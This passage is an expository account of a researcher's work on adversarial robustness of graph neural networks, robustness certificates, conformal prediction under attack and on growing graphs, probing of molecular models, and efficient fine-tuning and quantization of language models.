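| RGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
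| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| GRAND | 84.0 | 47.3 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

At the smallest budget, five of the defenses beat the undefended GCN by only 3 to 7 points. APPNP, also undefended, did better than all five. These are averages over five data splits that often differed by around 10 points, so the order among the weaker models means little. The Soft Median clearly did better, but at budgets of 50% and above it too was less accurate than the network without edges.

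Hou and colleagues offer an explanation. Each false neighbor still shifts a median a little, and the shifts add up. Their own model, RUNG, gives each edge the weight

max(0, 1/y − 1/γ),

where y measures how different the model's current representations of the two endpoints are, and γ is a threshold. Once y reaches γ, the edge has no influence at all. The intuition is the same as in Bojchevski's robust spectral clustering. The threshold forces the attacker to use links between similar nodes, which do less harm. RUNG's results are impressive, but Hou and colleagues designed the attacks on it themselves, and someone else may find a stronger one.

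Some of the old defenses did better in the newest large test. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran over 453,000 experiments and found that GNNGuard was the best defense on citation networks, with GRAND second. On Cora, six established evasion attacks that changed a single edge fooled an undefended GCN on 26% to 32% of target nodes, but GNNGuard on only 7% to 8%.

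The two sets of results are compatible because Ngo and colleagues mostly studied attackers who do not know the defense. They consider this the practical case and deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a defense's core mechanism. They also compared adaptive and non-adaptive versions of one attack, PR-BCD, from the 2021 study of large graphs that Bojchevski co-wrote, and found only marginal differences. GNNGuard thus seems useful against attackers who have not studied it, but that is a weak basis for security because the method and its code are public.

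A low error rate under attack can also be misleading, because the model may be ignoring the graph. On Chameleon, a network in which neighbors often have different labels, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no attack changed any prediction. Ngo and colleagues also found that common tests exaggerate how fragile GNNs are, because the tests include too few nodes with many edges. Even without a defense, GNNs misclassified such nodes in only 5% to 28% of cases.

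Mujkanovic and colleagues had not tested adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked data. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that a biased test setting had distorted earlier results for adversarial training, but that the method significantly improved robustness in more flexible models that learn how to spread information through the graph. Adaptive attacks also have limits. According to *EvA* (2025), attacks that follow the slope of the loss are still far from optimal, so even a careful test gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness.

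### Certificates against attackers who control whole nodes

A certificate gives a lower limit on a model's robustness. Bojchevski's 2020 method covered only changes to a small number of attributes, but someone who controls an account in a social network can rewrite its entire profile. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) developed a certificate for this stronger attacker in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*. Yan Scholten of TUM led the work, and Bojchevski contributed from CISPA. The team presented it at NeurIPS in 2022.

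The 2020 method treated the model as a black box. Scholten and colleagues instead used the fact that, in a GNN, a node's attributes can affect another node's prediction only through messages that travel along edges. Their method makes many random copies of the graph, deleting each edge with probability p_d and hiding all of each node's attributes with probability p_a, then takes the majority prediction across the copies. If every message from the attacker's nodes is missing from a copy, the attacker cannot have influenced the prediction for that copy.

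Let Δ be the probability that at least one such message gets through. In the worst case the attacker decides the answer whenever this happens, and so can take a share Δ away from the leading label and add a share Δ to the runner-up. If p₁ and p₂ are their original shares, the prediction is safe as long as

p₁ − Δ > p₂ + Δ.

Suppose the attacker controls one node two steps from the target, with a single path between them. Its message arrives only if both edges survive and its attributes remain visible, so

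Δ = (1 − p_d)² (1 − p_a).

In one experiment p_d was 0.31 and p_a was 0.794, which makes Δ about 0.10. For a direct neighbor it would be about 0.14, because the message crosses only one edge. For several nodes, Scholten and colleagues use the upper bound 1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…, with one factor for each node. They do not know which nodes the attacker controls, so they assume it controls the ones with the largest Δ.

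If the leading label has 80% of the answers and the runner-up 15%, Δ must stay below 0.325. Three nodes two steps away give 0.27 and four give 0.34, so the guarantee covers three such nodes, but it would cover only two direct neighbors. It holds whatever the attacker writes in those nodes' profiles, however many attributes they have. A certificate that counts changed attributes is almost useless here, since rewriting one node can change thousands of them.

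The new certificates are also faster to compute. On Cora-ML they needed about 2,000 random copies and 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds of preparation, compared with a million copies and up to 25 minutes for the 2020 method. Removing about 8% of the edges in Cora-ML made the guarantees much stronger, because fewer edges mean fewer messages to intercept, and accuracy remained at 80%. The stronger guarantees assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the removal of edges.

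The method's guarantee is limited because Δ grows with every node the attacker controls. Once Δ reaches one half, the certificate fails, even if the model gives the same answer for every copy. False edges are a more serious gap because each one can open new paths for messages. The guarantee would therefore not cover the owner of the bots in Bojchevski's dissertation, who both edits profiles and befriends real users. It also would not cover an attacker who controls the target itself in the experiment above, since that version of the model always receives the target's own attributes.

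### What trained models encode, and why deep ones fail

At CISPA Bojchevski also studied how graph models learn when nobody attacks them. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) asked what chemical information a model encodes when it learns to predict a molecular property. They kept the trained model fixed, took the list of numbers it computes for each molecule, and trained a linear classifier on these lists to detect something else, such as a benzene ring. If this "probe" succeeds, the lists contain that information in an easily usable form.

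The probe's area under the ROC curve, averaged over ten chemical structures, was between 96.5 and 99.6 for four transformer models, which do not rely only on messages between neighbors, and 92.5 for the GCN. For GIN, another GNN, it was 79.9, lower than the 84.4 that the probe achieved on the raw input. GIN can in theory distinguish more graphs than a GCN can, so this theoretical ability is a poor guide to what a model learns.

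The team also replaced a chemical group in each molecule with hydrogen and compared the model's output before and after. For the amide group, the output shifted in nearly the same direction every time, which is better evidence that the model represents that group. For some properties, models with random weights encoded as much information as trained ones, so a high score on a simple probe does not show that the model learned the property in training.

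The work with Burkholz dealt with graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbor. GATs usually work best with two or three layers, and researchers had mostly blamed oversmoothing for the poor results of deeper ones. Mustafa, Bojchevski and Burkholz (2023), in *Are GATs Out of Balance?*, found another cause in the way training starts. For each neuron in a hidden layer, they proved that

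‖w_in‖² − a² − ‖w_out‖²

stays constant if training proceeds in very small steps. Here w_in and w_out are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and a is its attention weight.

With the usual random starting values, the incoming and outgoing weights are out of balance near the end of the network. If the last hidden layer has 64 neurons and there are seven classes, the outgoing weights have an average squared length of about 0.2, compared with 1 for the incoming weights. A related law links the gradients of the two sets of weights, so the larger incoming weights can change only slightly relative to their size. Adding layers makes the problem worse, until most of the network barely trains.

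Mustafa and colleagues set the attention weights to zero at the start and rescaled the others so that both sides had equal length. On Cora, this raised the accuracy of a ten-layer GAT from 39.3% to 80.2%, and that of a five-layer one from 75.5% to 79.9%. The method clearly makes deep GATs trainable, but it is less clear whether the extra depth is useful, since going from five layers to ten added only 0.3 points.

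## Cologne: a professorship and guarantees about uncertainty, 2023–2026

In March 2023 Bojchevski announced that he would join the University of Cologne as a tenured professor of computer science. His Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab aims for models that are robust, uncertainty-aware, privacy-preserving, fair and interpretable as well as accurate. According to the University of Cologne, the lab also wants methods that can handle the "long tail" of real data, such as anomalies and manipulated or shifting data. Most of his best-documented work since the move concerns uncertainty.

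In September 2023 he became a core scientist at the university's Center for Data and Simulation Science. In June 2024 he helped organize the first seminar in a series on "Next Generation Graph Neural Networks", with Christian Sohler of Cologne and Michael Schaub and Christopher Morris of RWTH Aachen. The German Research Foundation has funded his work on uncertainty since 2024, through its priority program on the theory of deep learning. The plan for the project, *Uncertainty Guarantees for Graph Neural Networks*, covers fixed and growing graphs, shifting data, attacks, and guarantees for subgroups.

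Soroush H. Zargarbashi was the lead author of five papers with Bojchevski on this subject between 2023 and 2025, and still listed CISPA as an affiliation in 2025. Simone Antonelli worked with them on the first. Mohammad Sadegh Akhondzadeh, who had led the study of molecule models, moved to Cologne and worked on two of the later papers. Vijay Lingam, another author of the molecule study, worked with Bojchevski on attacks and language models.

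### Sets of labels instead of single answers

Even a prediction with a robustness certificate may be wrong, and the probabilities a GNN assigns to its labels often don't match how frequently the model is right. Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

It needs some cases with known labels that the model did not train on, called the calibration set. A score s(x, y) measures how badly label y fits case x. One simple choice is 1 minus the model's probability for y. With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the threshold τ is the k-th smallest score among the true labels, where

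k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new case is then

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ τ}.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.8. If the model gives four labels probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, their scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, so the set contains the first two.

The proof depends on exchangeability, the condition that the order of the data points does not affect their joint probability. If it holds, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to be the lowest of the 100, the second lowest, and so on. The probability that it is among the 90 lowest is therefore 90%, and those are exactly the cases in which it is no higher than τ. The argument holds regardless of the model's quality, although a poor model produces larger sets.

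The 90% coverage is an average over cases and possible calibration sets, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Coverage could be 99% for one group of nodes and 70% for another. It also depends on which calibration cases happen to be drawn. With 99 of them, the coverage of any one threshold falls between about 87% and 93% roughly two-thirds of the time.

Zargarbashi's papers on graphs mostly use a score called adaptive prediction sets (APS). It adds up the probabilities of all labels the model gives a higher probability than y, plus a random fraction of y's own probability. The simple score in the example tends to cover easy cases too often and hard ones not often enough, and APS is designed to correct this.

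### Learning from the neighbors' scores

Exchangeability can hold even though the nodes of a graph influence one another, because it does not require independence. Suppose the graph is fixed and the model has access to all its nodes and edges, but not to the labels of the calibration and test nodes. Every node then has a definite score for each label. If the analyst picks the calibration nodes at random from the same pool as the test nodes, each node in the pool has the same chance of being picked, and the usual proof applies. The model must also give the same predictions however the nodes are numbered, as almost all GNNs do. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion in parallel with Bojchevski's group, in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks*. The guarantee could fail if, say, a platform labeled only its most popular accounts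 and then applied the threshold to all accounts.

A valid set can still be too large to be useful. At ICML, Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Graph Neural Networks*, presented a way to make the sets smaller by using the graph a second time. Their method, DAPS, replaces each node's score with a mixture of its own score and those of its neighbors:

s′(v, y) = (1 − λ) s(v, y) + λ · (average of s(u, y) over the neighbors u of v).

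Suppose a paper on genetics has a score of 0.9 for "genetics" because its abstract is unusual, but the papers it cites average 0.5 for that label. With λ = 0.5, its new score is 0.7. If true labels have fewer very high scores, the threshold falls, and fewer false labels get into the sets. The mixing uses no labels from the calibration or test nodes, so the guarantee still holds. Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained sets of similar or smaller average size, and many more sets that contained only the correct label.

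DAPS relies on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues pointed this out but tested only citation and shopping networks, where homophily is strong. In *HeAD-CP*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested DAPS on ten networks with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows the average number of labels per set for seven of them.

| Network | Edges joining nodes with the same label | APS | DAPS |
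|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 5% | 8.54 | 9.40 |
| Texas | 6% | 2.88 | 3.18 |
| Chameleon | 23% | 3.04 | 3.14 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 38% | 3.62 | 3.52 |
| Citeseer | 74% | 2.63 | 2.52 |
| PubMed | 80% | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Cora | 81% | 1.89 | 1.52 |

Coverage was at least 90% throughout, so the guarantee held. DAPS made the prediction sets 20% smaller on Cora but up to 10.6% larger on six of the ten networks. If most neighbors have a different label, averaging tends to raise the true label's score. The test somewhat disadvantages DAPS because Phan and Nguyen fixed λ at 0.5 everywhere, while the original method tunes it on labeled nodes and could choose a smaller value.

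To fix this, Phan and Nguyen use the model's own predictions to estimate how far each node agrees with its neighbors. One version of their method moves a node's score away from its neighbors' average when the node mostly disagrees with them. No version was best on every network, and their automatic rule for choosing one achieved only about two-thirds of the possible gain. *Valid for Free* (2026) proposes a simpler check, which measures homophily among nodes with known labels, subtracts the amount expected by chance, and leaves the scores unchanged if nothing remains. Both fixes keep the main idea of DAPS and change only when to apply it.

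### Graphs that grow

The argument for fixed graphs does not hold for social networks, which gain members every day. A new node's messages change the predictions and scores of its neighbors, including calibration nodes. A threshold computed last month is therefore based on outdated scores.

*Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, ICLR 2024) addresses this by recalculating the threshold whenever the graph changes. The method runs the trained GNN on the current graph and computes new scores for the calibration nodes, without retraining the model. If every node is equally likely to arrive at any moment, new nodes affect calibration and test nodes in the same way on average, so the scores of the two groups are again exchangeable. The guarantee is the same whether a node's label is predicted on arrival or years later, but it doesn't hold if the analyst looks at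 several prediction sets for the same node and chooses a favorite.

A graph that satisfies the assumption about nodes is either empty or dense, meaning that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Real networks are much sparser, since people don't make ten times as many friends when a platform becomes ten times as large. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore also considered networks in which edges arrive in random order. A person with 100 friendships is then much more likely to appear early, and so to be in the calibration set, than a person with one. To compensate, they weight each calibration node by 1 divided by its number of edges when they compute the threshold.

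In their experiments on seven networks, when nodes arrived one at a time, coverage differed from the 90% target by 0.04 to 1.25 percentage points with recalculation and by 2.7 to 6.4 points with the old threshold. On Cora-ML, the differences were 0.28 and 5.86 points. When edges arrived one at a time, coverage was off by 0.3 to 3.0 points with the weighted version and by 3.5 to 7.8 points with the old threshold.

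The old thresholds usually gave too much coverage, which made the sets larger than necessary. Without the true labels, nobody can tell whether a broken guarantee has led to too much coverage or too little. A more serious limitation is that the experiments added nodes and edges in random order, so they met the assumptions by design. A real citation network grows in a particular order, with new papers citing older ones and whole topics appearing at once. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that real graphs may violate both assumptions, and suggest combining their method with existing corrections for data that drifts.

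### Prediction sets under attack

An attacker violates exchangeability on purpose. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, tiny changes to the test images reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction almost to zero. The attacker can also poison the calibration set, making the threshold so strict that it excludes true labels.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, combined conformal prediction with randomized smoothing to guard against both. They average each label's score over many noisy copies of the input and calculate the most that a small change to the input can move this average. The set then includes every label that could have met the threshold before the attack. An earlier method by Gendler and colleagues calculated this limit from the average alone. The new method, CAS, uses the whole distribution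 of noisy scores, which rules out more worst cases that could not occur and so gives smaller sets. It also works for graphs, where it builds on Bojchevski's 2020 certificate.

The example with 99 calibration cases shows how the defense against poisoning works. If an attacker may have altered one of them, the true 90th smallest score can't be higher than the 91st smallest in the altered data, so using the 91st is safe. CAS improves on this by working out which scores the altered cases could really have had.

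On CIFAR-10, flipping the label of one calibration image lowered the ordinary version's coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and flipping two lowered it to 85.9%. The robust version kept coverage at 90.0% and 90.1%, while the average set grew slightly, from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62. Protecting against changes to the images can enlarge the sets much more. When the attacker could alter every calibration image by a distance of up to 0.25, the average set had 7.32 of the ten labels, which is nearly useless.

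The main obstacle was computation, because CAS ran the model on 10,000 noisy copies of each input. With fewer copies, the estimates become less certain, so the sets have to grow. On ImageNet, CAS with 2,000 copies and a 90% target returned all 1,000 labels.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduced the number by asking a yes-or-no question about each copy: does the label's score meet the threshold? Their method, BinCP, first finds a threshold that the true label meets in at least, say, 60% of the copies for nine out of ten calibration cases. If an attacker can move an image by a distance r and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a share p of "yes" answers can fall no lower than

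Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.6, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this is about 0.40. BinCP therefore accepts any label that gets a "yes" from at least 40% of the copies. One such calculation serves for all inputs, while CAS needs at least one for every calibration or test case.

Counts of "yes" and "no" also allow tighter estimates from small samples, so about 150 copies were enough on CIFAR-10. BinCP produced smaller sets than CAS in experiments on photographs and on Cora-ML. The Cora-ML result is less informative than it looks, because the model had seen the whole clean graph in training and could in principle resist every later change by memorizing that graph. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski say that a realistic kind of attack on graphs "is still not addressed".

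### One noisy copy

Even 150 runs per input are a lot for a large model. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) reduced this to one in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration case and once to each test case, then applies ordinary conformal prediction. They prove that the same formula as before limits how much an attack can reduce coverage, and they compensate by setting a higher coverage target in advance. Keeping 90% coverage with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 requires a target of about 96.3%. With 99 calibration cases, that means using the 97th smallest score instead of the 90th.

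On ImageNet, the sets were about as small as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. Processing 1,000 images with a large vision model took 33 seconds, compared with 71 minutes for 128 copies. The time saved makes it practical to use better models, which give smaller sets. BinCP still does better if computing time is no concern.

RCP1's guarantee also differs somewhat from that of CAS and BinCP. With those two methods, if the ordinary set for the clean input contains the true label, the robust set contains it after any permitted attack, apart from a small allowance for estimation error. RCP1 guarantees 90% coverage only on average over the random noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the guarantee, so a user would have to draw fresh noise and keep it secret. The sets also vary more, because the same image can get two labels with one draw and five with another. That may be acceptable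 for sorting millions of photographs, but it is harder to justify to a patient whose list of possible diagnoses depends on the draw.

RCP1 bounds the coverage itself rather than the scores, so it also applies to predictions of numbers. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended the idea to image segmentation, where the aim is to limit the share of pixels that the model misses in, for example, a car.

### Stronger attacks and work on language models

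Bojchevski also continued to look for weaknesses. He wrote *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* with Lingam and Akhondzadeh for ICLR 2024. It is about attackers who falsify some of the labels a GNN trains on, which can happen when the labels come from crowds of paid or anonymous users. The three found serious flaws in how researchers had evaluated such attacks, much as the CISPA study had for defenses. They also developed simple attacks that did more damage than existing ones.

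EvA, a 2025 project with Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Jimin Cao, replaces the slope-based search for harmful edges with a genetic one. It starts with many random sets of edge changes, tests each on the model, and keeps the most harmful. It then combines and slightly alters these to produce the next generation. On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. The search needs only the model's output, so it can also be used for goals that have no slope, such as making a certificate fail or pushing true labels out of conformal sets. But it has to run the model many times.

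His work on language models has been more about efficiency than trust. SVFT, which he developed with Lingam and others and presented at NeurIPS in 2024, adapts a trained model to a new task by changing very few numbers. It splits each weight matrix into its singular vectors and values, W = UΣVᵀ, and replaces it with

U(Σ + M)Vᵀ,

where training changes only a few entries of M. In the smallest version M is diagonal, so a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 4,096 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. SVFT achieved up to 96% of the performance of full retraining while training at most 0.25% of the parameters.

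KurTail (2025), which Akhondzadeh led, compresses language models by storing numbers in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values. A few extreme numbers can stretch the scale so far that most of the others end up with the same value. QuaRot, an earlier method, spreads out the extremes by applying a fixed random rotation to the data. KurTail instead learns a rotation that reduces kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Meta's Llama-3-8B had an average benchmark score of 67.2 uncompressed, 49.7 with QuaRot, and 57.3 with KurTail, which thus recovered somewhat less than half of what QuaRot had lost.
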